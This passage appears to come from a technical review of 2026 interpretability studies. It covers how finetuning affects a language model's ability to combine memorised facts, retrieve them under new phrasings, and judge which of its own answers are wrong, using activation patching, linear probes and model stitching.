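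Training cut every example off at 512 tokens, so the models may have learned less from legal texts, which are long, than from texts in the other fields. Only some of TruthfulQA's questions concern health, law or finance, so a fall in the overall score doesn't show that a model has become less accurate in its own field. Paramkusham calls the measure "factual calibration", but it doesn't compare the model's confidence with its accuracy.

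### Facts that a model memorises but can't combine

In *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize*, Dai, Rao and colleagues (2026) moved hidden states between layers to find out where in the network access to memorized facts fails. They finetuned Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models on facts from a biomedical and an academic database. Before finetuning, the models could answer at most 6% of the questions about these facts. Two of the facts were that the embryo expresses the protein IGFBP3 and that the drug mecasermin targets IGFBP3. A test question that required both facts asked which drug targets a protein that the embryo expresses.

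After LoRA training on 1,000 biomedical facts, six models recalled about 99% of the single facts but correctly answered only 8% to 18% of the questions that combined those facts. They scored 77% to 87% on questions about what two drugs have in common, but the right answer to these is often one the model has already memorised for each drug separately.

The group's method, self-patching, is a form of activation patching that uses only the model's own states:

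1. The finetuned model reads the combined question, and the researchers store the hidden states of "embryo" after every layer.
2. The model reads the same question again. After a target layer, such as layer 18, the researchers overwrite the state of "embryo" with the one from a source layer, such as layer 27.
3. The remaining layers compute from there, and a program checks whether the answer is now right.
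4. The researchers repeat this for every pair of source and target layers. When the two layers are the same, the model runs as usual.

Causal tracing requires a prompt that the model answers correctly, but self-patching also works on questions the model gets wrong. Self-patching adds no outside information, so a right answer after patching shows that the model's states already contained useful information.

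The table compares self-patching with two alternatives on the combined biomedical questions: prompting the model to write out two reasoning steps, and inserting a state from an unrelated question.

| Model | No change | Written reasoning | Unrelated state | Self-patching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 7.8% | 13.2% | 15.0% | 44.0% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 11.4% | 28.8% | 18.4% | 54.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 12.4% | 39.0% | 19.4% | 50.4% |

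The most effective source layers formed an early group and a late group, and copying states from either group into middle layers worked. Copying them into late layers didn't help, presumably because attention had already carried the information about "embryo" to the end of the question. Dai and colleagues conclude that finetuning stores new facts in early or late layers. In their account, this is enough for direct recall, but it doesn't make the facts available to the middle layers, where facts are combined.

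The self-patching scores are upper limits because a question counted as solved if any pair of layers gave the right answer. Qwen2.5 3B has 36 layers, so self-patching had 1,296 attempts at each question. The control with unrelated states inserted each state only into the layer it came from, so it had 36 attempts. A fair control would have had as many attempts as self-patching.

Recovery from late layers may also occur because the model needs more computation. To answer the combined question, it has to find IGFBP3 and then look up the drug. If it finds IGFBP3 only at layer 27, few layers are left for the second step. Moving that state back to layer 18 sends it through layers 19 to 27 again. The results for written reasoning fit this explanation, since the model can write down the protein and then start again from the first layer. The results for early source layers don't, because moving an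 early state into the middle skips layers instead of repeating them.

The location of useful states changed during training. When the models had just memorised the facts, they rarely answered the combined question correctly, but patching a state from one layer into another often produced the right answer for some pair of layers. In the runs that later succeeded, patching worked in 73% of cases for Llama 3.1 8B and 63% for Qwen2.5 7B, while the unpatched models answered correctly in only 12% and 5%. With more training, more pairs worked, until the model needed no patching. In other runs this progress stopped, probably because the model already predicted the memorised answers so well that the loss was too low to change it much further.

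Full finetuning sometimes made facts easier to combine than LoRA did. When Dai and colleagues trained a separate copy of Qwen2.5 3B for each question, the copies answered 61% of the combined questions after full finetuning and 32% after LoRA. For the two smaller Llama models, the choice between full finetuning and LoRA made almost no difference.

They then tried to encourage the useful change during training. They added a penalty for the distance between a middle and a later hidden state of the same entity:

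$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}} = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{i \in T}\frac{\lVert h_i^{\text{mid}} - h_i^{\text{late}} \rVert^2}{\lVert h_i^{\text{late}} \rVert^2}$$

$T$ contains the entity's tokens. Training treats the later state as a fixed target, so the penalty changes only the layers up to the middle one. In Qwen2.5 3B, the middle layer was layer 18 and the later layer was layer 27. The other models used the same relative depths, 0.50 and 0.75.

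Without any patching, this raised accuracy on combined questions from 9.6% to 18.7% in Qwen2.5 3B and from 8.9% to 10.6% in Llama 3.2 1B. Recall of single facts stayed at about 98% or higher. These gains don't depend on choosing the best layers for each question, so they are more convincing than the self-patching scores, but much smaller.

In the pilot runs, pulling layer 11 towards layer 18 gave 15.3% accuracy and pulling layer 18 towards layer 11 gave 15.9%, compared with 10.2% for ordinary finetuning. The benefit therefore doesn't require moving information down from later layers. It may come partly from making early and middle states more alike, since aligning two late layers raised accuracy only to 11.7%.

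### When the wording of the request matters

A model can also fail to state a single fact because the request has an unfamiliar form. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, separated the two kinds of learning by training models in two stages. In the first stage, one copy of Pythia-410M learned 1,000 invented country-capital pairs as statements, while another learned them as statements and in four other forms, such as questions and instructions. In the second stage, both copies learned 1,000 new pairs, all as statements. The table shows how often each copy then gave the right capital for the new pairs:

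| Request | Statements only in stage one | Five forms in stage one |
|---|---|---|
| The capital of X is | 0.995 | 0.997 |
| X's capital is | 0.039 | 0.165 |
| The capital of X: | 0.024 | 0.993 |
| - Capital of X: | 0.000 | 0.977 |
| X capital: | 0.000 | 0.227 |

Both copies had learned the new facts about equally well, but only the second could reliably retrieve them from a list entry ending in a colon. Neither had been trained on that exact format. The first copy still scored 0.000 on the list entry after training four times as long on the new facts.

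A first training stage helped even when it taught nothing true about capitals. Mean accuracy on the two forms "The capital of X:" and "- Capital of X:" was 0.944 after a first stage with currencies and 0.681 after one with wrong capitals, compared with 0.012 after training on statements alone. The model had evidently learned something general about how to respond to a request.

Jang and colleagues looked for this in the hidden state at the end of the request, just before the answer. In the copy trained only on statements, they replaced the list entry's state with the state from "The capital of X is" for the same country. Accuracy on the list entry rose from 0.000 to 0.963. The reverse replacement lowered accuracy on the statement from 0.997 to 0.023.

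A state from a request about another country worked almost as well, with an accuracy of 0.951 at layer 4 of 24. That state can't contain the capital of X, so the fact must reach the end of the request in later layers. This agrees with the usual account of recall, in which attention carries the fact there from the subject's tokens.

At such an early layer, however, replacing the state is similar to editing the prompt. A state from a prompt that mentioned no country still gave an accuracy of 0.734 at layer 4, so most of the effect there came from the final word. Simply ending the list entry with "is" gave 0.948. By layer 6, the state without a country gave only 0.02, while states from prompts that mentioned one still gave 0.70 to 0.78, so the useful part of the state at that depth depends on more than the last word.

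Changing the model's state during the second stage had a lasting effect. While the model learned the new facts from statements, Jang and colleagues shifted its state before each answer towards the state that another form produces. They then tested the model without the shift. Accuracy on "The capital of X:" was 0.943, compared with 0.024 after ordinary training and 0.100 after training with a random shift. In Qwen2.5 1.5B, training with a random shift raised accuracy from 0.482 to 0.722, and training with the targeted shift raised it to 0.993.

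A medical model could have the same problem if it learned drug names from articles and then had to complete terse entries in patient records. The failure would probably be milder than in Pythia-410M, because Qwen2.5 1.5B already retrieved 60% of the capitals from the list entry without help, and larger assistants have been trained on many more ways of asking. Developers may be able to improve retrieval of the other facts by adding a few examples in other forms. When 5% of the facts also appeared as requests, accuracy on the list entry for the others rose to 0.381, compared with 0.003 when the extra examples were reworded statements.

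### Predicting which facts new knowledge can build on

How a model represents a fact before finetuning also seems to matter. Mehri and Schütze (2026), in *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, tested whether models can extend a new rule to cases they weren't trained on. For example, they assigned each continent an arbitrary animal, such as a crab for Europe and a zebra for Asia. A model learned that Paris goes with the crab, without any mention of continents, and then had to choose an animal for Munich. To choose correctly, it had to use what it already knew about the two cities.

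They repeated this for 70 kinds of facts in eleven models with 2 to 27 billion parameters. Before finetuning, they measured how well a linear probe on the last token of a place's name could predict its continent. Across the 70 kinds of facts, the correlation between the probe's accuracy and how often the finetuned model chose the right animal for new places was 0.87 to 0.92 in each model.

A simplified calculation shows why this might happen. Suppose one training step adds a small multiple $\eta$ of the state for Paris to the output head's vector for "crab". The score of "crab" for another place then changes by

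$$\Delta s = \eta\,(h_{\text{Paris}} \cdot h_{\text{place}})$$

If the state for Paris is (2, 1), for Munich (2, −1) and for Tokyo (−2, 1), the dot product with Paris is 3 for Munich and −3 for Tokyo. A training step that teaches the model "crab" as the animal for Paris therefore makes "crab" more likely for Munich and less likely for Tokyo. If the states didn't separate continents, the same step would not favour "crab" for other European cities. The experiments trained all weights, so this is only a rough picture.

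The original model's ability to state the original fact was a weaker predictor than the probe's accuracy. The model's accuracy on the continents correlated with success on new places at 0.63 to 0.74, but this fell to 0.40 to 0.58 after accounting for the probe's accuracy. The probe remained a strong predictor, at 0.70 to 0.82, after Mehri and Schütze jointly accounted for the original model's accuracy, the numbers of answers and training examples, and how often the places appear in a large collection of pretraining text.

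When a model chose the wrong animal, that animal's continent was among the probe's top three guesses more often than expected by chance. The probe's guesses matched 21.5% of all errors, compared with 8.8% after the researchers shuffled the wrong answers. The original model's own top three continents matched 11.5%, compared with 7.3% after shuffling.

These results are correlational because nobody varied how linearly the model encodes a fact and then repeated the finetuning. The frequency control counts mentions of a place, not statements of its continent, so frequently stated facts could be both easier for a probe to read and easier to generalise from. The method uses the layer that performed best in cross-validation for each kind of fact, so the results don't link generalisation to a particular depth.

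If the pattern holds in medicine, a developer could use a probe to predict which new rules a model will extend correctly. For example, a hospital might assign a handling code to each class of drug and train its model on the codes for some of the drugs. The model would be more likely to give the right code for the other drugs if a probe could already read each drug's class from its name. A good score on ordinary questions about drug classes would be weaker evidence that the model will give the right codes.

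## What finetuning does to error detection

Training a model on facts doesn't reliably teach it which of its answers are wrong, and often makes it worse at judging what it can answer. Yet a probe can detect planted errors about as well after training as before. The hidden states may therefore still contain information about errors that the model's stated judgments don't reflect, although the evidence comes from different models and different kinds of training.

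No layer-by-layer study covers both error detection and knowledge readout in a domain-finetuned text model. The nearest evidence comes from *Understanding Multilingual Medical ASR Adaptation Through Layer-Wise Analysis* (Kahali, Bose and colleagues, 2026), which studies a model that transcribes medical speech.

### Error signals in medical speech recognition

Kahali and colleagues finetuned Whisper-Small, a speech recogniser with a 12-layer encoder that turns audio into hidden states and a decoder that turns these states into text. They trained it first on 997 English recordings of medical phrases, then on a mix of English and German. They measured its word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words in the correct transcript.

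For the error probe, they ranked 100 English clips by word error rate and kept the best and worst thirds, with 33 clips in each. They then trained classifiers at every encoder layer to tell the two groups apart. The score is an F1 averaged over both groups, where guessing gives about 0.5:

| Model | Word error rate | Best probe score | Best layer | Mean over layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before finetuning | 19.87% | 0.721 | 2 | 0.666 |
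| After English medical speech | 13.61% | 0.619 | 6 | 0.569 |
| After English and German medical speech | 12.48% | 0.556 | 11 | 0.509 |

Finetuning improved the transcripts but made the remaining errors harder to predict. These changes were barely visible in the encoder's overall geometry, since CKA between the original encoder and the English medical one was at least 0.946 at every layer.

With only 66 clips, a score near 0.7 has a standard error of roughly 0.06, so the drop from 0.721 to 0.619 could be chance. The total drop to 0.556 is harder to attribute to chance. But Kahali and colleagues ranked the clips again after each stage, so the three probes had different labels, which alone could lower the score. The clips also average only about 50 characters, so one misheard word can move a clip into another third of the ranking. The shift of the best layer from 2 to 11 means little, because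 scores differed significantly between layers only in the original model. The study measures error detection at each layer, but it measures accuracy only at the decoder's output, through word error rate.

Finetuning can also strengthen an error signal. In *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026), the best probes on five unmodified models separated honest from dishonest conditions with an AUROC of 0.725 to 0.838. After finetuning on wrong answers, AUROC was 0.162 to 0.275 higher. The study warns that the probes may be detecting traces of the finetuning rather than honesty. Finetuning on wrong answers is also very different from finetuning on a domain such as medicine.

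### Training on facts and training on judgments

Fu and colleagues compared two kinds of SFT on factual questions. Knowledge training used the questions with their correct answers. Judgment training asked the model whether it could answer each question correctly, and trained it to reply "yes" or "no" depending on whether its answer was in fact right. They also gave each model knowledge training followed by judgment training. The AUROCs in the table show how well the model's "yes" probability separated questions it answered correctly from those it got wrong:

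| Model | Accuracy, before and after knowledge training | AUROC before | After knowledge training | After judgment training | After both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 20% → 22% | 0.519 | 0.503 | 0.732 | 0.730 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 35% → 41% | 0.529 | 0.494 | 0.784 | 0.777 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 39% → 51% | 0.739 | 0.519 | 0.777 | 0.790 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 53% → 60% | 0.724 | 0.682 | 0.812 | 0.824 |
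| Qwen2.5 14B | 66% → 72% | 0.762 | 0.766 | 0.792 | 0.830 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 68% → 72% | 0.819 | 0.793 | 0.829 | 0.839 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74% → 76% | 0.672 | 0.634 | 0.717 | 0.735 |

Knowledge training lowered AUROC in every model except Qwen2.5 14B, but most of the drops were small. If the test had 1,000 questions, as in the supplementary runs, an AUROC of 0.72 would have a standard error of about 0.016, so a drop of 0.03 could easily be noise. The two smallest models could not drop much because their judgments were close to guessing before the training. Only Qwen2.5 3B had a large drop. The supplementary runs, which required exact matches with the answer key, showed a larger drop for Qwen2.5 7B, from 0.735 to 0.592, and again none for the 14B model.

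Knowledge training shifted the models' errors in different directions. Qwen2.5 7B underestimated its own accuracy more often. It output "no" for 39% of the questions it would have answered correctly, up from 20%, and "yes" for 36% of those it got wrong, down from 51%. The 32B model became more overconfident, with "yes" for 73% of the questions it got wrong, up from 62%. The same threshold adjustment therefore wouldn't work for both.

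Judgment training raised AUROC in all seven models. In six of them, accuracy changed by at most 3 percentage points, so changed labels probably explain little of their AUROC gains. The seventh, the smallest, lost 14 points of accuracy. Judgment training after knowledge training brought every model above its original AUROC while keeping most of the accuracy gain.

Llama 2 was an exception. Its 7B and 13B versions had an AUROC of 0.500 after knowledge training, after judgment training and after both. A value of exactly 0.500 may mean that the model gave every question the same score. If so, this form of training failed, but the hidden states might still contain a signal.

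Researchers have also tried judgment training in medicine. *MedHal* (2025) finetunes models to detect false statements in medical text, and compares a medical model, a general hallucination detector and a general-purpose model as starting points. *MedHallu* (2025) compares medically finetuned models with general ones as detectors, and notes that nobody had tested this systematically before. Both papers score the models' outputs, so they don't show at which layers medical training affects detection.

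### Where each kind of training acts

Fu and colleagues adapted Meng and colleagues' causal tracing to find how deep in the model the answerability judgment occurs. They measured how much of the original "yes" or "no" returned when they restored each state. In Qwen2.5 7B, recovery peaked at layer 20 or 21 of 28 for each of six wordings of the request, tested on the same 40 questions. Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters showed a similar peak at about two thirds of their depth.

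Fu and colleagues conclude that the judgment arises later than the fact, placing the fact at about one third of the depth. But they took that figure from Meng and colleagues' work on GPT-2 and didn't trace facts in Qwen. The peaks also lie at different tokens. The peak for judgments was at the tokens after the question, while facts had one peak at the subject and another, in later layers, near the end of the prompt. A fair comparison would trace the answer and the judgment in the same model at the same token positions.

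The weights give some independent evidence. For each layer, Fu and colleagues measured the total size of the change,

$$\|\Delta W_\ell\|_F = \sqrt{\sum_{i,j} (\Delta W_{\ell,ij})^2}$$

after one pass of full finetuning on Qwen2.5 7B. Knowledge training mainly changed the early and middle layers, while judgment training made only small changes before the late layers. Both used the same amount of data. This fits a simple explanation of the mismatch. If knowledge training alters the states that reach the late layers but hardly adapts those layers, they may turn the new states into a judgment that was only right for the old ones.

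That explanation is tentative because the size of a weight change is a poor predictor of its effect. The result also differs from that of Zhao and colleagues, who found the largest changes in the last layers but measured only attention matrices.

### Updating the judgment with the facts

In their main experiment, Fu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B much more heavily, with five passes over 5,000 TriviaQA questions. Accuracy on these questions rose from 0.680 to 0.874, but the AUROC of the model's judgment of whether it could answer fell from 0.702 to 0.458, and the finetuned model classified almost every question as one it could answer.

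This training also damaged the model's answers to questions outside the training set. On 1,000 of these questions, accuracy fell from 0.672 to 0.546 and AUROC from 0.688 to 0.519. Accuracy on MMLU's multiple-choice questions rose slightly, a pattern Chen and colleagues also found after medical finetuning. Three further runs with a larger batch size gave a mean AUROC of 0.627 on the outside questions, so the drop to 0.519 is probably larger than usual.

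The remedy has three stages. The first tries to teach facts with as little disruption as possible. The model writes 32 answers to each question, and a program corrects only the wrong part. If the model writes "It's a common painkiller, and I think the generic name is ibuprofen", the program replaces "ibuprofen" with "acetaminophen". The loss covers only the answer itself, so training doesn't push the model towards a new style.

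During this stage, Fu and colleagues save several checkpoints, which are copies of the model at different points in training. They then freeze these checkpoints and train a separate LoRA correction for the judgment:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{|Q|(T+1)}\sum_{q \in Q}\sum_{t=0}^{T}\log P_t(y_{q,t} \mid q)$$

Here $Q$ is the set of questions and $T+1$ is the number of checkpoints. The label $y_{q,t}$ is "yes" if checkpoint $t$ answers question $q$ correctly and "no" otherwise, and $P_t$ is the probability that checkpoint $t$ gives to that label when the judgment correction is applied. The label for the Tylenol question might be "no" at an early checkpoint and "yes" at a later one, so to succeed the correction has to respond to the model's current state rather than memorise one label per question.

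The last stage uses reinforcement learning. The model reasons briefly, outputs "yes" or "no", and then either answers or explains why it can't. A "yes" earns 2 points if the answer is correct and loses 2 if the answer is wrong and the question is marked as unanswerable. A "no" earns 0.5 points if the question is unanswerable and the explanation is valid, and loses 1 if the question is answerable. If the model has a probability $p$ of answering correctly and its explanations are always valid, the expected reward is $4p-2$ for "yes" and $0.5-1.5p$ for "no", so "yes" has the higher expected reward when $p$ exceeds about 0.45.

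| Training | Accuracy, trained questions | AUROC, trained questions | Accuracy, other questions | AUROC, other questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.680 | 0.702 | 0.672 | 0.688 |
| Ordinary knowledge training | 0.874 | 0.458 | 0.546 | 0.519 |
| Corrected answers | 0.966 | 0.575 | 0.679 | 0.603 |
| Corrected answers and judgment training | 0.967 | 0.803 | 0.699 | 0.770 |
| All three stages | 0.961 | 0.817 | 0.692 | 0.809 |

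The row for corrected answers is the best evidence that learning facts can harm the judgment. Accuracy on the other questions barely changed, but AUROC still fell from 0.688 to 0.603, so general damage to the model's answers can't easily explain the drop. Judgment training then accounts for most of the recovery. Across four runs of the first two stages, AUROC averaged 0.777 (standard deviation 0.009). Accuracy averaged 0.675, which is not clearly higher than the original model's.

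The full method mostly reaches a level of error detection that was already possible without the update. EliCal, an earlier method that trains a model to express its confidence, reached an AUROC of 0.810 on the original Qwen2.5 7B but lowered accuracy to 0.622.

A judgment can also go out of date with little change in AUROC. Fu and colleagues updated the model in three rounds with different questions and kept the judgment correction from round one. Its AUROC fell only from 0.798 to 0.754, but the share of wrong answers it approved in advance rose from 45.5% to 75.2%. When they retrained the correction after each round, AUROC stayed near 0.80 and that share fell to 19.5%. A hospital that regularly updates a medical model would therefore need to recheck its threshold even if the ranking of questions still looks good.

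Even after retraining, the model's judgment depends partly on familiarity. On a set of 1,460 questions, adding incorrect but related sentences raised the mean "yes" score from 0.599 to 0.772, while accuracy fell slightly, from 0.408 to 0.397. Adding unrelated words lowered the score to 0.184 without lowering accuracy. Medical finetuning makes medical terms more familiar to a model, so it might make the model overconfident about medical questions, but nobody has tested this with the same method.

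Changing the training procedure may prevent some of the damage. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026) reports smaller drops in TruthfulQA scores for Qwen3 4B, with competitive results on the target tasks. However, TruthfulQA doesn't measure how well a model detects errors in its own answers.

### A steady probe during reinforcement learning

Bangera and Gupta found almost no change in an error signal during OLMo-2-1B's reinforcement learning on grade-school arithmetic. They compared 13 checkpoints, from training step 200 to step 2,600. Accuracy on the first attempt rose from 58.0% to 61.3%. The share of problems that the model solved at least once in 256 attempts rose from 94.5% to 96.9%, a gain of only three problems out of 128.

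For the probe, they planted a mistake in an early step of a correct solution and had the model write the rest. They then read the hidden state at a number in a later step that depended on the wrong one. At layer 11 of 16, the AUROC for mistakes made by adding 3 stayed between 0.798 and 0.840 across all 13 checkpoints. They also probed every layer in five of the checkpoints. In the table, the spread is the highest AUROC minus the lowest, and the half-width is half the average 95% confidence interval:

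| Layer | Relative depth | Mean AUROC | Spread | Half-width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 | 0.517 | 0.039 | 0.050 |
| 6 | 0.38 | 0.983 | 0.008 | 0.009 |
| 11 | 0.69 | 0.933 | 0.034 | 0.020 |
| 13 | 0.81 | 0.864 | 0.073 | 0.031 |
| 16 | 1.00 | 0.811 | 0.054 | 0.036 |

The curve had nearly the same shape at all five checkpoints, peaking at layer 6. Bangera and Gupta count a layer as unchanged if its spread is less than twice the half-width, and 16 of the 17 layers pass. If they had allowed only one half-width, every layer from 11 to 16 would have failed.

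The checkpoints all draw on the same pool of problems, so their errors are probably similar, which makes twice the half-width too generous a limit for the spread between them. It would be a reasonable limit for five independent measurements, whose spread would average about 1.2 half-widths by chance and exceed two only about 5% of the time. The limit would miss real changes at the last layer, where AUROC could differ by 0.07 between checkpoints and still count as unchanged. At layer 6, the probe's AUROC is so close to 1 that it has little room to improve.

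The claim of no drift is also slightly too strong. For results that were wrong by a scale factor, the training step explained 34.5% of the variation in AUROC between checkpoints. If this figure comes from a linear fit to 13 points, the p-value is about 0.035. One such result among three kinds of error could be chance, and the total spread in AUROC was only 0.033. The probe's score also depends on the sample. At layer 11, AUROC was about 0.10 higher in the runs that covered every layer, a larger difference than any found between checkpoints. Bangera and Gupta attribute it to a larger set of solutions.

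The method can detect some effects of training. A probe distinguished early from late checkpoints with an AUROC of 0.93 at the answer token, but was close to chance at the reasoning steps. This makes a large hidden change at the reasoning steps less likely.

The result still comes from just one small model, and the gain was only 3.3 percentage points. The earliest checkpoint had already had 200 steps of this training, so there is no measurement from before it began. Bangera and Gupta expect that a probe trained before reinforcement learning would keep working, but they trained a new probe for each checkpoint and didn't test this.

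### Why the results seem to conflict

The studies disagree less than they seem to, because they measure different things:

| Study | Training | Source of the score | Errors | Change in the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fu and colleagues | SFT on facts | Model's "yes" or "no" | The model's own, before it answers | Usually worse |
| Bangera and Gupta | Reinforcement learning on arithmetic | Probe | Planted | Almost none |
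| Kahali and colleagues | SFT on medical speech | Probe | The model's own, with new labels after each stage | Worse |

A model's stated judgments can get worse while a probe's accuracy stays steady, but Fu and colleagues didn't train a linear probe on their finetuned models. They tested other signals, such as the probability of the answer and the agreement between repeated answers. After ordinary knowledge training, these reached AUROCs of only 0.53 to 0.57 on questions outside the training set. The problem therefore extended beyond the words "yes" and "no", but all these signals come from the output, so the hidden states might still have contained more information about errors.

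The medical speech study shows that a probe's score can fall too, at least when the labels change. The kind of training may also matter, because SFT on facts pushes a model towards answers it may never have given, while reinforcement learning makes its own successful attempts more likely. A direct test would measure both a probe's score and the model's stated judgments over the same training.

### Stitching two versions of a model together

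Laubrock compared probes with answers in six general models before and after their training as assistants. One of the tasks, judging whether statements were true, is a form of error detection, though the training is not domain finetuning. Some of the statements were negated, such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China."

He measured both with $d'$, which he calculated from AUROC as $\sqrt{2}\,z(\text{AUROC})$. A $d'$ of 0.43 corresponds to an AUROC of 0.62. A $d'$ of −0.50 corresponds to an AUROC of 0.36, which means the answers tend to rank the cases in the wrong order. With 748 pairs of statements, the highest possible $d'$ is 4.54.

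| Statements | Model | Probe before | Probe after | Answers before | Answers after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negated | OLMo 2 7B | 4.54 | 4.54 | 0.80 | 3.10 |
| Negated | Apertus 1.5 8B | 4.54 | 4.54 | −0.88 | 4.54 |
| Various facts | OLMo 2 7B | 2.15 | 2.05 | 1.79 | 1.84 |
| Various facts | Apertus 1.5 8B | 1.95 | 2.09 | 1.41 | 1.68 |

For the negated statements, the information was available before training, but the answers reflected it poorly or reversed it, and SFT corrected this. The answers about various facts already performed almost as well as the probes, so SFT had less room to improve them.

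Training could also make a judgment worse. When the models judged whether German texts came from a person or an AI, $d'$ fell by an average of 0.34 across the six model families. On textbook summaries, it fell during SFT from −0.12 to −0.50 in OLMo 2 and from 0.43 to −0.04 in Apertus. OLMo 2's later training stages, including reinforcement learning, changed it by only 0.06. This fits the small effect of reinforcement learning in Bangera and Gupta's study, which also used an OLMo 2 model.

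Laubrock used model stitching to find the layers responsible. A stitched model runs the first $\ell$ layers of one version and passes the hidden states to the remaining layers of the other. This can work without an adapter because both versions started from the same weights. If SFT had changed only the final readout, the upper layers alone should determine how well the stitched model judges. The table shows the results for 300 pairs of negated statements, where the maximum $d'$ is 4.15. Both models have 32 layers.

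| Layers 1–8 | Layers 9–16 | Layers 17–32 | OLMo 2 | Apertus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Base | Base | 0.63 | −0.87 |
| SFT | SFT | SFT | 3.20 | 4.15 |
| Base | SFT | SFT | 3.76 | 4.15 |
| Base | Base | SFT | 0.38 | −0.94 |

Using only the upper half of the SFT version did not repair the answers, but also taking layers 9 to 16 from the SFT version repaired them completely. The important weight changes for this task were therefore in the second quarter of the network.

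For the authorship task, the changes were in even earlier layers. In Apertus, placing 24 SFT layers on top of the first 8 base layers gave a $d'$ of 0.59, slightly above the base model's 0.43. The reverse combination gave −0.50. In OLMo 2, replacing only the base model's first 6 layers with SFT layers lowered its $d'$ to −0.48.

These stitched models don't always behave like a mixture of the two versions. On the textbook summaries, 6 of 18 combinations for Apertus and 4 of 18 for OLMo 2 scored reliably above or below both original models. Replacing only the first layer of Apertus's base model with the SFT version's gave 0.73, higher than either original. Stitching barely changed judgments about various facts, but those judgments were well above chance, and judgments near chance may be easier to disrupt. On short chat messages, early SFT layers also failed to reproduce the effect of SFT. Stitching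 can therefore show which weights are enough to produce a change, but not exactly where the model computes the judgment.

### Moving hidden states between versions

Activation patching can separate how a model processes the text from how it processes the question about it. Laubrock ran both versions of the model on the same prompt and, after a chosen layer, replaced one version's hidden states at selected tokens with the other's.

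On the textbook summaries, swapping the two models' states for the text at layer 16 made almost no difference. The Apertus SFT model went from −0.04 to −0.11 with the base model's text states, and the base model stayed at 0.43 with the SFT model's. The change from finetuning was in the states of the tokens after the text. The SFT model rose to 0.41 with the base model's states for those tokens, and the base model fell to −0.42 with the SFT model's. OLMo 2 showed the same pattern.

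The negated statements gave a similar result at layer 16. Moving the SFT model's states after the statement into the base model raised $d'$ from 0.63 to 3.26 in OLMo 2 and from −0.87 to 4.15 in Apertus.

At lower layers, however, the representation of the statement itself had changed. On a set of 100 pairs, the OLMo 2 base model scored 0.34 and the SFT model 3.09. Moving only the SFT model's states for the statement at layer 12 raised the base model to 2.59. The share of the repair that this transferred was

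$$\frac{2.59 - 0.34}{3.09 - 0.34} = 0.82$$

The share of the repair transferred by the statement's states fell to 33% at layer 16 and to zero from layer 20, by which point the information had moved to the tokens after the statement. At layer 12 the share was still 75% when the statement came before the question, so OLMo 2 had learned to encode negated statements differently even before processing the question. In Apertus, the statement's states never transferred more than 23% of the repair with the original prompt. For authorship, the text's states in Apertus carried part of the change up to layer 12. Finetuning therefore partly changed the representation as well as the readout, especially in OLMo 2.

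Laubrock also tested whether probes trained on one version of a model still worked on the other. At the text's tokens, authorship probes lost at most 0.15 $d'$ on average. Many of these probes scored at their maximum, which could hide a loss, but on the short chats, where they did not, the largest loss was still only 0.16. At the last token of the prompt, where the answer forms, the average loss in the upper third of the network was 0.7 to 1.9. A new probe could still read authorship there, although less well than before in some models. If error signals behave like authorship, a developer who keeps an old error probe after finetuning would do better to apply it to the text's tokens than to the last token of the prompt.

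A little evidence suggests that such signals can survive medical training. *The Truth Stays in the Family* (2026) derived truthfulness scores with a probe on Mistral 7B, a general model, and transferred them to LLaVA-Med, a medical model that also processes images. Accuracy rose from 48.8% to 55.0%. This modest gain comes from a single experiment, which doesn't show at which layers the signal survived.

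### Teaching a judgment with 2,000 labels

Whether SFT improves a judgment may depend on whether the training data gives the model practice at it. Laubrock searched OLMo 2's SFT data and found 2,685 requests to judge whether a statement was true, but none to judge whether a text came from an AI. Consistent with this explanation, truth judgments about negated statements improved and authorship judgments got worse. SFT on medical exam questions gives a model little practice at spotting errors.

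He then tested this idea by finetuning the OLMo 2 base model with LoRA on 20,000 general conversations, with or without 1,994 authorship judgments about news texts. The table gives the $d'$ of the answers, averaged over three runs:

| Test texts | No judgments added | Correct labels | Random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other news from the same source | −0.30 | 4.28 | 0.13 |
| Local newspaper articles | −0.06 | 2.18 | −0.06 |
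| Textbook summaries | −0.12 | 1.39 | 0.03 |
| Short chat messages | 0.04 | −0.58 | −0.21 |

Finetuning on correct labels greatly improved the model's answers on three kinds of text but made them worse than chance on chats. The hidden states still contained the right information about the chats, since a new probe reached 1.32, compared with 1.42 before finetuning. But the features that mark AI writing in news partly mark human writing in chats. An authorship probe trained on news in the base model also ranked the chats in the wrong order, and its scores correlated at 0.68 with the finetuned model's answers, compared with 0.04 after training on random labels. Finetuning had apparently taught the model to use a signal it already had, even on the chats, where that signal was misleading.

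A few thousand labelled errors might likewise be enough to improve a medical model's stated judgment. But if wrong answers differ from right ones in different ways in cardiology and dermatology, training on cardiology labels alone could make the model's stated judgment worse in dermatology, even if a probe trained on dermatology could still find the errors there.
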